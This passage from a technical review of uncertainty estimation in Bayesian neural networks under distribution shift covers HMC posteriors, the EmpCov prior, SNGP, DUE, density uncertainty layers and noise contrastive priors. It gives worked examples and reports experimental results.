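Even when the data determine a weight, its posterior spread need not reflect the size of past errors. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, proves this for a Gaussian distribution over a network's last-layer weights, fitted by maximizing the ELBO. For the usual likelihoods, if the mean predictions and noise level are held fixed, the Gaussian's covariance depends on the inputs and the mean predictions but not on how far the labels were from those predictions.

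In a linear model, a weight that the training data leave undetermined does not harm the mean prediction. Izmailov and colleagues show more generally that if the prior has mean 0 and covariance Σ₀, shifting an input by a vector v in a direction the training inputs never covered leaves the mean prediction unchanged and increases the variance by $v^\top \Sigma_0 v$. Here v is (0, 3) and the variance grows by 9. The MAP solution makes the same prediction as the posterior mean, so the two are equally accurate.

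This changes when the sum passes through a nonlinear function, as it does in a neural network. The most common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose y = max(0, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) plus noise, and the new input has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3. About half of the sampled values of θ₂ are negative and give an output of 0. The rest give positive outputs, with nothing to offset them, so the average is

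$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, 3\theta_2)\big] = \frac{3}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.2.$$

The MAP solution sets θ₂ to 0, where the prior is highest, and its output stays at 0. The Bayesian model becomes less certain, with the standard deviation of its outputs growing to about 1.75, but its prediction also moves upwards without any support from the data. In a classifier, shifts like this can change which class the model predicts.

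### Corrupted digits and photographs

Izmailov and colleagues sampled their posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The method treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is minus the logarithm of the posterior density. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. A random test then rejects some end points to correct for errors in the simulation. Given unlimited time, the samples come from the exact posterior. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set, and most runs on a fully connected network took 10,000 steps per sample. They drew 100 samples for each network and discarded the first 10.

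They began with a puzzling result from earlier work by Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson, who had used HMC on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On clean photographs, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and MAP was 69% accurate, although people could still recognize the objects.

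The new experiments used smaller networks and many more kinds of shift. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network under some of the corruptions. The network was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Test digits | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
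| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The closest approximation to the posterior has the lowest accuracy on five of the six corrupted sets. A shortage of samples doesn't explain this, because accuracy under the brightness corruption was still only about 23% with 1,200 samples instead of 100.

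Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, had similar trouble. Under the brightness and fog corruptions, one version of the Bayesian network was no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers. The convolutional Bayesian networks were nearly 20 points less accurate than both MAP and the ensemble, although the fully connected networks all did about equally well. On new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, the Bayesian networks beat MAP but not the ensemble.

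Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian helped on some corruptions, where they matched MAP, but all the standard priors did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. "Cold" posteriors, which concentrate the samples around the best-fitting weights, helped with noise but also did poorly under brightness and fog.

Lower accuracy may be acceptable if the predicted probabilities reflect it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the small Bayesian networks had better average log-likelihood and calibration error than MAP. But they were far behind the ensemble when the corruption was severe, and under heavy pixelation and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) they did worse than MAP on both measures.

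A posterior that classifies altered pictures poorly can still be good at flagging unfamiliar ones. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, took the HMC samples from the larger CIFAR-10 network and used low confidence as a sign that a picture came from another dataset. The AUROC was 0.87 for house numbers and 0.85 for photographs of other classes, compared with 0.79 and 0.83 for an ensemble.

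### Why the weights keep their prior

In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training picture. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels. Their Lemma 1 covers any feature that is 0 in all the training data. If the prior treats a first-layer weight $\theta_k$ on that feature as independent of the other weights, written $\theta_{-k}$, then

$$p(\theta \mid D) = p(\theta_k)\; p(\theta_{-k} \mid D).$$

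The proof uses the argument from the two-weight model. The network multiplies $\theta_k$ by 0 before doing anything else with it, so the likelihood does not depend on $\theta_k$, however many layers follow.

Noise gives these pixels new values, so every hidden unit receives a sum of random contributions. With 100 dead pixels at a value of 1 and a prior variance of 0.01, the setting in the MNIST experiments, the sum has a variance of 1. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that as the value of a formerly dead pixel grows very large, the class that a sampled network chooses comes to depend only on the network's weights and not on the rest of the image. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded and that one class scores clearly higher than the others.

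Proposition 2 extends the lemma to features that do vary, but only together. Suppose every training input satisfies

$$\sum_{j} c_j x_j = c_0$$

for some constants c, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Then for each unit in the first layer, with weights $\theta_j$ and bias b, the combination $\sum_j c_j \theta_j - c_0 b$ keeps its prior if the weights and bias have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. To see why, rotate the axes so that one of them points along this combination. The Gaussian prior looks the same after rotation, and the training inputs all have the value 0 on the new axis, so Lemma 1 applies.

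Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training. Together they contribute (θ₁ + θ₂) times that value to a hidden unit, so the data can determine the sum of the weights but not the difference. If a corruption sets the first pixel to 2 and the second to 0, the contribution becomes 2θ₁, which equals (θ₁ + θ₂) + (θ₁ − θ₂). The sum may be known precisely, but the difference still has its prior variance, which is 2 under N(0, 1) priors. Checking each pixel separately would not reveal the problem, because each varied in training and both new values may be ordinary.

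Izmailov and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST by finding the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the low-variance directions, the spread of the HMC weights almost exactly matched the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along only the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the Bayesian network but barely affected MAP. Noise along the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally.

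In a convolutional network, dead pixels at the border matter less, because each filter also passes over the middle of the picture. It matters more whether the small patches under the filter satisfy a linear rule. Moving a digit sideways barely changes the patches, and the Bayesian networks performed well on such shifts. Noise, however, breaks any linear rule among neighbouring pixels.

By the same reasoning, HMC should also do poorly with very small training sets, because they leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, MAP was 66.4% accurate and HMC 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate.

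### Why ensembles and rougher approximations escape

A deep ensemble averages several MAP solutions. In each of them, regularization pushes the weights on a dead pixel towards zero, so noise in that pixel has little effect on the predictions. Even without regularization, training leaves these weights near their starting values, which are usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues chose larger starting values, networks trained in the ordinary way were less robust to most corruptions.

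But the members then also have the same weight for the dead pixel. In the two-weight model, each would have θ₂ = 0, so setting x₂ = 3 would not increase the ensemble's variance. The ensemble's robustness comes from the assumption that an unfamiliar feature has no effect, and nothing in the training data supports this assumption over any other.

Other approximations also stay close to MAP. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units in a trained network that already ignores the feature. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from the last stages of training, when the weights on unused features are already small.

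Variational inference with independent Gaussians avoids this failure for a subtler reason. For the two pixels that always agree, in a linear model with unit noise and 24 training cases at 1 or −1, the true posterior has a variance of 0.04 for θ₁ + θ₂ and 2 for θ₁ − θ₂. Independent Gaussians must give the sum and the difference the same variance. The best fit gives each weight a variance of 0.04, so the sum and the difference each have a variance of 0.08. When one pixel changes to 2 and the other to 0, the true posterior adds 2.04 to the predictive variance, but the approximation adds only 0.16.

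So the approximation is more robust because it is wrong about the difference. This protection fails for a feature that is always 0, because the posterior of its weight is independent of the other weights and the approximation can match the weight's wide prior exactly. Many MNIST pixels are always 0, which may be why variational inference also scored 8 points below MAP under Gaussian noise.

Molecular fingerprints have the same property. If no training molecule contains a particular fragment, the input for that fragment is always 0 during training, but it can be 1 for molecules in a new chemical series. The training data do not determine the weights on such inputs. This could have contributed to the variational network's erratic results in the drug-discovery study, though the study did not test for it.

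### A prior that follows the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues proposed giving a small prior variance to the weights that the data leave undetermined. They centre the inputs, compute their covariance matrix Σ, and use the prior

$$p(\theta^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

for the weights of each first-layer unit, where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal direction in which the training inputs have variance σ², the prior variance is ασ² + ε. Where the inputs never varied, it is only ε. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the patches. They call this the EmpCov prior, for empirical covariance. It depends on the training inputs but not on their labels or on x*, so it remains a fixed prior.

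In the two-weight model with ε = 0.0001, setting x₂ to 3 now raises the predictive variance by 0.0009 instead of 9. In the ReLU version, the mean moves by 0.012 instead of 1.2.

The prior helped most where the theory predicted it would. On MNIST, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant that was consistently competitive with deep ensembles on log-likelihood and calibration error.

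Wang and Aitchison show that, apart from ε, the prior is equivalent to using the ordinary Gaussian prior and multiplying the inputs by the square root of Σ. A direction in which the training pictures never varied is multiplied by zero before it reaches the network. The prior restores accuracy by shrinking the weights that would have signalled something new. If the new variation is noise, as in a corrupted photograph, ignoring it is right, and higher uncertainty would be a nuisance. But in the fingerprint example, the new fragment may determine whether a molecule works, and with this prior the fragment would barely change the network's prediction or raise its uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, which do not show whether the prior makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

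Zellner's g-prior (1986) makes the opposite assumption. Wang and Aitchison point out that it uses the inverse of Σ and so favours large weights where the inputs vary little. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01, with α = 1 and ε ignored, EmpCov gives the weights prior variances of 1 and 0.01, while the g-prior gives 1 and 100. In a linear model with 24 training cases and unit noise, setting the second feature to 3 adds about 0.09 to the predictive variance under EmpCov and 36 under the g-prior. Wang and Aitchison suspect that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions probably carry little information, and that the g-prior suits informative features measured on very different scales. To choose between them, a user therefore has to know in advance whether new variation in a low-variance feature would be informative.

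EmpCov also doesn't help much with some corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed. On MNIST, the prior barely helped the convolutional network with brightness and fog. Both corruptions raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, the output of a filter changes by c times the sum of its weights. If that sum is negative and c is large enough, every output of the filter becomes negative, and the ReLU sets them all to 0.

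To fix this, Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero. It greatly improved results under brightness and fog corruptions but not under Gaussian noise. They designed it after identifying the cause of these failures, which nobody can do for a shift they have not yet seen.

EmpCov is also limited because a feature that varies a lot in training may not remain useful. In one test, the training digits contained ten extra pixels that gave away the correct class, and the test digits did not. These pixels varied a great deal in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0% with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary prior, and its negative log-likelihood was nearly twice as high (1.15 versus 0.60).

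### Later work on sampled posteriors

Wang and Aitchison found that EmpCov only brought Bayesian networks level with ensembles. Their own method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the internal features of a batch of corrupted test pictures until their means and covariances match those of the training pictures. They applied it to the existing samples from the larger CIFAR-10 network without changing the weights. Accuracy at the highest level of corruption rose by 24.6 points for HMC and 12.4 for an ensemble, which left the two about equal. The sampled networks could evidently classify the pictures once the features were back in the range seen in training. ShiftMatch needs a batch of test pictures with the same kind of corruption, so it cannot adjust for a single new input.

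Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in *Position* that sampling, which once took 10 or 100 times longer than training, now takes about as long as training if it begins from a good starting point that training has found. They also defend the ordinary Gaussian prior, citing recent networks that perform very well with it. In the results they collect, sampling generally matches or beats ensembles and other trained networks, for example on CIFAR-10. But most of these tests use data like the training data, where the Gaussian prior also did well in 2021. The one test on unfamiliar inputs measures how well they are detected, and sampling part of the language model Llama 3 raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. This agrees with Wang and Aitchison's result but doesn't show how accurate such posteriors are on corrupted inputs.

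Izmailov and colleagues ran a single HMC chain for each network. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives some evidence that several chains would not have found better solutions. On two small regression tasks with shifted inputs, combining ten HMC runs did not considerably improve the error or the coverage of the predicted ranges over a single run. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, do report benefits from more varied samples, including on shifted images, but their sampler uses noisy gradients instead of full passes through the data, and such samplers often produce networks that are too similar.

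Model averaging can work better under natural shifts than under artificial noise. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognize sleep stages from electrical recordings of ordinary mice. They tested the networks on mice with narcolepsy, on recordings from other laboratories and on rats. Averaging over approximate posteriors generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted recordings, and methods that combined separately trained networks did best. The nine methods did not include HMC, and most started from the MAP solution or averaged several such solutions, so their success is compatible with the 2021 results. Sørensen and colleagues still regard the value of approximate Bayesian averaging under shift as unsettled.

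### Less variation on unfamiliar inputs

So far the wide prior has produced too much variation on new inputs, but a fixed posterior can also vary less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports this for time-series encoders, which are networks that turn a stretch of data into a list of numbers for other models to use. The researchers drew weights from each encoder's approximate posterior, measured how much these numbers varied between draws, and divided that variation by the variation on the encoder's own training source. A ratio above 1 means more uncertainty than on the training source.

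Across three encoders, each tested on eight datasets, the ratio generally rose with the statistical distance between a dataset and the encoder's source, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.93. But an encoder trained on the sound of a generator had a ratio of 0.75 on shaft torque measurements and 0.78 on human movement. The encoder trained on torque had a ratio of 0.96 on human movement.

Toure and colleagues give a small construction to show how this is possible. An encoder has two inputs and two outputs, and output j is

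$$z_j = a_j\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

The four weights are independent Gaussians. a₁, a₂ and b₁ each have mean 1 and variance 1, while b₂ has mean 2 and variance 4. The source inputs, (0, 1) and (0, −1), vary only in the second direction, and the new inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), vary only in the first. All four inputs have length 1.

For independent a and b, the variance of the product is

$$\operatorname{Var}(ab) = \big(\operatorname{Var}(a) + \mathbb{E}[a]^2\big)\operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{Var}(a)\,\mathbb{E}[b]^2.$$

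On the source data, each output is $a_j b_2$ up to sign, with variance (1 + 1) × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12. On the new data it is $a_j b_1$, with variance (1 + 1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The standard deviation on the new data is √3/√12 = 1/2 of that on the source data, so the encoder is half as uncertain about inputs in a direction it has never encountered.

The construction assumes this posterior rather than deriving it from training, so it proves only that such a reversal can happen. Toure and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause in their acoustic encoder. In the two-weight linear model with equal priors, the reversal is impossible between inputs of equal length, because data can only reduce a weight's variance from its prior value. It does occur under EmpCov, where the disagreement variance is 0.04 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 0.0001 at the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

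Uncertainty can also stop rising as inputs move farther away. The most distant dataset, on electricity consumption, was about 420 units from both the acoustic and the torque source. On that dataset, the torque encoder's ratio was 1,878, but the acoustic encoder's was 2.8, slightly lower than its ratio on a torque dataset less than a hundredth as far away.

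## Distance-aware networks and priors stated at made-up inputs

A fixed prior on the weights does not guarantee that uncertainty rises as inputs move away from the training data, so researchers have tried to build this behaviour into networks. Distance-aware networks measure how far a new input lies from the training inputs and derive the uncertainty from that distance. Other methods make up unfamiliar inputs during training and state a prior for the predictions at those inputs. In both approaches, the distribution over the weights is the same for every test input.

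### Gaussian processes on learned features

A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole functions by means of a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. With a prior variance of 1 and a single training case whose noise variance is 0.1, the variance of the function at distance d from that case is

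$$1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1}.$$

The variance is 0.09 at the training input, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Farther away, it levels off at its prior value of 1, and the mean prediction returns to the prior mean.

Distances between raw images mean little, because moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, therefore apply the Gaussian process to the features h(x) that a network computes in its last hidden layer. They call the method SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. To keep the computation small, it converts the features into D = 1,024 random waves,

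$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\big(b - W h(x)\big),$$

where W and b are random numbers that training never changes. A linear layer on top of Φ then approximates the Gaussian process. The variance of the logit for class k at a new input is

$$\operatorname{Var}_k(x^*) = \Phi(x^*)^\top \Big(I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_{ik}(1-\hat p_{ik})\,\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \Phi(x^*),$$

where $\hat p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives to class k for training case i. Each training case reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. A case counts for less the more confidently the network classifies it, since $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%.

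This variance cannot rise much above 1, its value under the prior. In a two-class problem, a logit of 4 means 98% confidence, and averaging over a variance of 1 lowers this only to 97%. So most of the loss of confidence on unfamiliar inputs must come from the mean logit, which tends towards zero far from the training features.

All of this depends on the features. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may give a lorry the same features as a cat, and the Gaussian process would then treat the lorry as familiar. SNGP tries to prevent this with spectral normalization. After each training step, it estimates the most by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a limit c. The networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction never changes by more than a fraction α of the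 change in the input, then a stack of m blocks satisfies

$$(1-\alpha)^m\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

With α = 0.5, one block leaves two inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as before. After ten blocks, the range is 0.001 to 58 times, which rules out very little. With α = 1, the lower bound is zero, because the correction could be −x, which would send every input to the same point. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that the limit c had to be about 3 to keep good accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not cover such a network, so the support for using spectral normalization in it comes from experiments.

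Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP, a Gaussian process and spectral normalization, separately and together on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary network had a calibration error of 0.153. Adding only the Gaussian process raised the error to 0.175, and adding only spectral normalization raised it to 0.178. Adding both lowered it to 0.090, close to the 0.087 of an ensemble of ten networks that took six times as long to run. The ensemble was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.6% for SNGP.

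### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a weakness in SNGP's random waves. The linear layer has a finite number of weights, so enough training data will determine all of them, and the variance then shrinks towards zero everywhere, including where there are no data. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's range was wide in a gap between training inputs after training on 1,000 cases. After training on a million cases from the same distribution, the range in the gap was as narrow as it was near the data.

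Their own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), avoids this by keeping the kernel itself and summarizing the training set with a few inducing points. These are made-up feature vectors whose function values u stand in for the full data; ten were enough for CIFAR-10. Training adjusts the network, the kernel and the inducing points together to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big),$$

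where $f_i$ is the value of the function at training case i. This is the ELBO again, but over function values instead of weights. The general approach, a Gaussian process whose kernel compares learned features, is called deep kernel learning.

Without further constraints, this objective rewards the network for discarding distances. In the exact Gaussian process that the ELBO approximates, the score contains the term $-\tfrac12 \log |K + \sigma^2 I|$, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training cases. For two cases with σ² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if their features are far apart, with a kernel value of 0. If the network moves them together until the kernel value is 0.99, the determinant falls to 0.04 and this term rises by 1.6. The term involves only training cases, but a network that ignores most differences among them is likely to ignore the same differences in new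 inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse.

DUE counters feature collapse with residual connections and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It also applies this limit to batch normalization, a rescaling step that can stretch distances by a factor of up to 12 in trained networks. SNGP leaves that step unconstrained. But van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that the steps that shrink an image inside the network do not preserve distances, so DUE's uncertainty may still be wrong.

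In tests of DUE, an earlier deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. With DUE's constraints it reached 0.959. The gain overstates the effect of spectral normalization because the comparison also changed the architecture. An ordinary network with the newer architecture reached 0.932. DUE scored 0.958, SNGP 0.940 and an ensemble of five networks 0.967.

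They also tested whether the uncertainty could be used to find errors. The task was to predict how much individual infants benefit from a treatment, in a dataset of about 750 cases with added covariate shift, and to pass half of the cases to an expert. DUE's RMSE on the remaining cases was 1.63 when the half passed on was random and 1.05, or 36% lower, when it was the most uncertain half. Choosing by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error of an ensemble by 32% and that of a Monte Carlo dropout network by 45%, so DUE's uncertainty was no more useful than dropout's for finding errors, although DUE had the smallest errors.

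### Density uncertainty layers

Instead of preserving distances through the whole network, one can measure at every layer how unusual an input looks. Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, start from Bayesian linear regression. If the noise variance is 1/β and each weight has prior variance 1/α, the predictive variance after N training cases is

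$$\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{2}{\beta N}E(x^*), \qquad E(x) = \tfrac12\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac1N\Big(X^\top X + \tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} I\Big),$$

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The quantity E, called the energy, is minus the log density of a zero-centred Gaussian fitted to the training inputs, apart from a constant. In the one-weight model, with N = 24 and α = β = 1, the energy is 0.48(x*)² and the variance is 1 + 0.04(x*)², as before.

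A density uncertainty layer applies the same rule to the features $h_\ell$ that enter layer ℓ. It adds noise to the output of each unit j, with variance

$$\gamma_{\ell j}\,E_\ell(h_\ell) + \beta_{\ell j}.$$

Training fits each layer's energy to the features of the training data and learns the two scale factors by maximizing the ELBO. If a later layer treats an unusual input as ordinary, the noise from earlier layers can still make the output uncertain.

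The inverse of Σ makes the noise large in directions where the training inputs varied little, as under the g-prior. A density layer would therefore be much more uncertain about a molecule containing a fragment that never occurred in training.

A Gaussian centred on zero has its lowest energy at zero, even if no training input was there. Park and Blei tested a case like this, with inputs between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. On the raw input, the energy is 0 in the middle of the gap and about 0.5 at x = 3, when it should be higher in the gap. The hidden layers can correct this. Suppose two hidden units output a constant 1 and |x|. The training data always pair 1 with a value between 2 and 4, so the pair (1, 0), which x = 0 produces, is very unusual. The energy is now 14 in the middle of the gap and still 0.5 at x = 3. In the experiment, uncertainty rose in the gap, while it stayed flat or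 collapsed under the other methods. This depends on the network learning features that give unusual values in the gap, which the training objective does not require.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, density layers lowered the calibration error of a small network to 0.004, compared with 0.013 for the best alternative. With a larger network, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.011. The results on unfamiliar images are harder to interpret because the methods were scored differently. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.800 with density layers and 0.681 with the next best method. Park and Blei scored their own method by how far the energy in one layer was from its usual value, and the others by their highest predicted probability. Under the energy score, an image with unusually low energy is also treated as unfamiliar,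 although low energy makes the layer's noise smaller. A network can therefore do well on this test while its predictions on house numbers remain confident.

### Training on invented inputs

A prior on the predictions is easier to state than a prior on the weights. Few people could say what the thousandth weight of a network should be, but many would agree that predictions should be uncertain on strange inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, turn this into a training objective. They add random noise to each training input x to make a new input $\tilde x$, and choose a wide distribution for the outcome there. The loss is

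$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ln p(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y \mid \tilde x)\,\|\,p(\tilde y \mid \tilde x,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the real data, and the second penalizes predictions that differ from the wide distribution at the made-up inputs. The number γ sets the balance between them.

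Suppose a training case has x = 2 and y = 5, noise moves the input to 2.6, and the prior on the output at that input is Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. If the network predicts a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL penalty is 47. With the same mean, the penalty is 0.8 for a standard deviation of 0.5, zero for 1, and 0.3 for 2, so it falls mainly on predictions that are too narrow. Because the prior's mean is the true label, the network still learns to predict sensibly near its data.

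For Bayesian networks, Hafner and colleagues apply the penalty only to the spread of the predicted mean and use it in place of the usual penalty on the weights. This raises the model uncertainty without inflating the noise estimate.

The method cannot generate every possible input, so Hafner and colleagues assume that a network that is uncertain just outside the training data will also be uncertain farther away. They checked this on a slightly sloped sine curve with labels in only two separate bands. A Bayesian network with an ordinary prior was overconfident outside the bands, but its uncertainty rose smoothly there with the new prior.

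They also predicted flight delays, testing on flights that took place after the training flights. When networks started with ten labels and received ten more at a time, those with the new prior had a much better log-likelihood on the later flights. With all 700,000 training flights, the negative log-likelihood was 4.38 with or without the new prior. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test flights, so the result provides little evidence about larger shifts.

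Noise produces better made-up inputs for some kinds of data than for others. For yes-or-no features, Hafner and colleagues suggest flipping some at random. In a molecular fingerprint, this would sometimes switch on fragments that no training molecule contains, so training would change the weights on those fragments, which would otherwise stay at their prior. But few of the resulting fingerprints would match a possible molecule. Adding noise to photographs produces grainy versions of familiar scenes, which differ greatly from pictures of new objects.

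Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, object that noise contrastive priors also distort the mean prediction, because one objective trains both the mean and the uncertainty. They train the mean first and the variance afterwards. The variance comes from a distribution q(λ | x) over the precision λ, which is one divided by the noise variance, with a prior p(λ) that matches the level of noise in the data. The loss is

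$$-\sum_{\text{train}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x,\lambda)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\lambda \mid x)\,\|\,p(\lambda)\big)\Big) + \sum_{\text{invented}} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\lambda \mid \hat x)\,\|\,p(\lambda)\big).$$

At an invented input $\hat x$ there is no label to fit, so the last term simply pulls the precision back to its prior.

To place these inputs, Segonne and colleagues estimate the density of the training inputs, draw points from it, and move each point step by step towards lower density. Unlike random noise, this keeps the invented inputs away from places where training data are plentiful. The method needs a good density estimate, because a poor one can leave points in uninformative places. In their one-dimensional example, invented inputs close to the training data were enough to produce the desired uncertainty farther away. Without them, the variance settled at an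 arbitrary level.

Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to large pretrained models in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. They construct a prior that favours weights whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the data, then fine-tune the models by variational inference with this prior. On image and text classification, the method significantly improved calibration, the choice of which cases to leave unanswered, and the detection of inputs with a new meaning, a task that goes beyond covariate shift.

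*Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation* (2026) addresses the shortage of realistic invented inputs by generating them with large vision-language models. It reports better predictions and more reliable uncertainty, especially when detecting unfamiliar inputs and when training data are scarce. But someone must still choose which kinds of unfamiliar input to generate before the real ones arrive. If x* is unfamiliar in some other way, the uncertainty at x* depends on how the network happens to generalize.

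### When distance and error disagree

Both families assume that predictions get worse as inputs become less familiar. Logistic regression shows that this need not be so. Suppose the probability that y = 1 is

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

The decision boundary is at x = 0, where both labels are equally likely. At x = 0.5 the more likely label is wrong 27% of the time, and at x = 5 it is wrong about once in 22,000 cases.

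In the first case, all 400 training inputs are near the boundary, at 0.5 and −0.5. If the model has the right form and estimates the slope as 2, the slope's posterior standard deviation is about 0.22 under a prior variance of 1. At x* = 5, even a slope two standard deviations too low gives a probability above 99.9%. The new input is 4.5 units from the nearest training input but far easier to classify than any of them, so a method that raises uncertainty with distance would make the prediction worse.

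Now suppose all the training inputs are at the extremes, 5 and −5. Every label will almost certainly match the sign of x. These labels show that the slope is positive, but slopes of 2 and 4 fit them almost equally well. At x* = 0.5, these slopes give probabilities of 73% and 88%. This input is also 4.5 units from the nearest training input, but here the error rate rises to 27%, and uncertainty should rise with it. An input at 9.5 is just as far from the training data and even easier to classify than those at 5. The difference depends on where the input lies relative to the boundary, so distance from the training data alone cannot distinguish these cases.

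The argument for making uncertainty grow with distance from the training data is that the model may have the wrong form. The training data at ±0.5 don't show that the logistic curve continues to x = 5. If it does, the model's forecast there has a negative log-likelihood of almost zero, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. If the curve reverses and the label is always 0, the model's negative log-likelihood is 10. The confident forecast is therefore better on average only if the curve has more than a 93% chance of continuing.

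Liu and colleagues make this argument in general form. They imagine a game in which nature may choose any relation between inputs and labels outside the familiar region, and ask for the forecast with the best worst-case score. With K classes, the answer for a broad family of scoring rules is

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\frac1K,$$

where π(x) is the probability that x belongs to the familiar region. If a two-class model gives 90% and π is 0.8, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

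This justifies caution when we know nothing about the relation elsewhere. It is too cautious when we have good reason to trust the model's form, as we may for a physical law. It also does not specify how to estimate π from distance. Liu and colleagues define distance as the average squared distance to the training inputs. With training inputs at 5 and −5, this equals (x*)² + 25, which is smallest in the middle of the gap, where the input is least familiar. Their Gaussian process does not have this problem because its variance depends mainly on nearby training inputs.

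### Car bodies, aerofoils and crashes

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) provides a test on data from computer-aided engineering (CAE). Its networks replace slow simulations of the air flowing around a car, and predict the air's pressure and friction at each point on the car's surface. They were trained on 3,252 fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested on 100 new fastbacks, 100 estate cars and 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot. The simulator uses the same equations for every car, so the change of body style is pure covariate shift.

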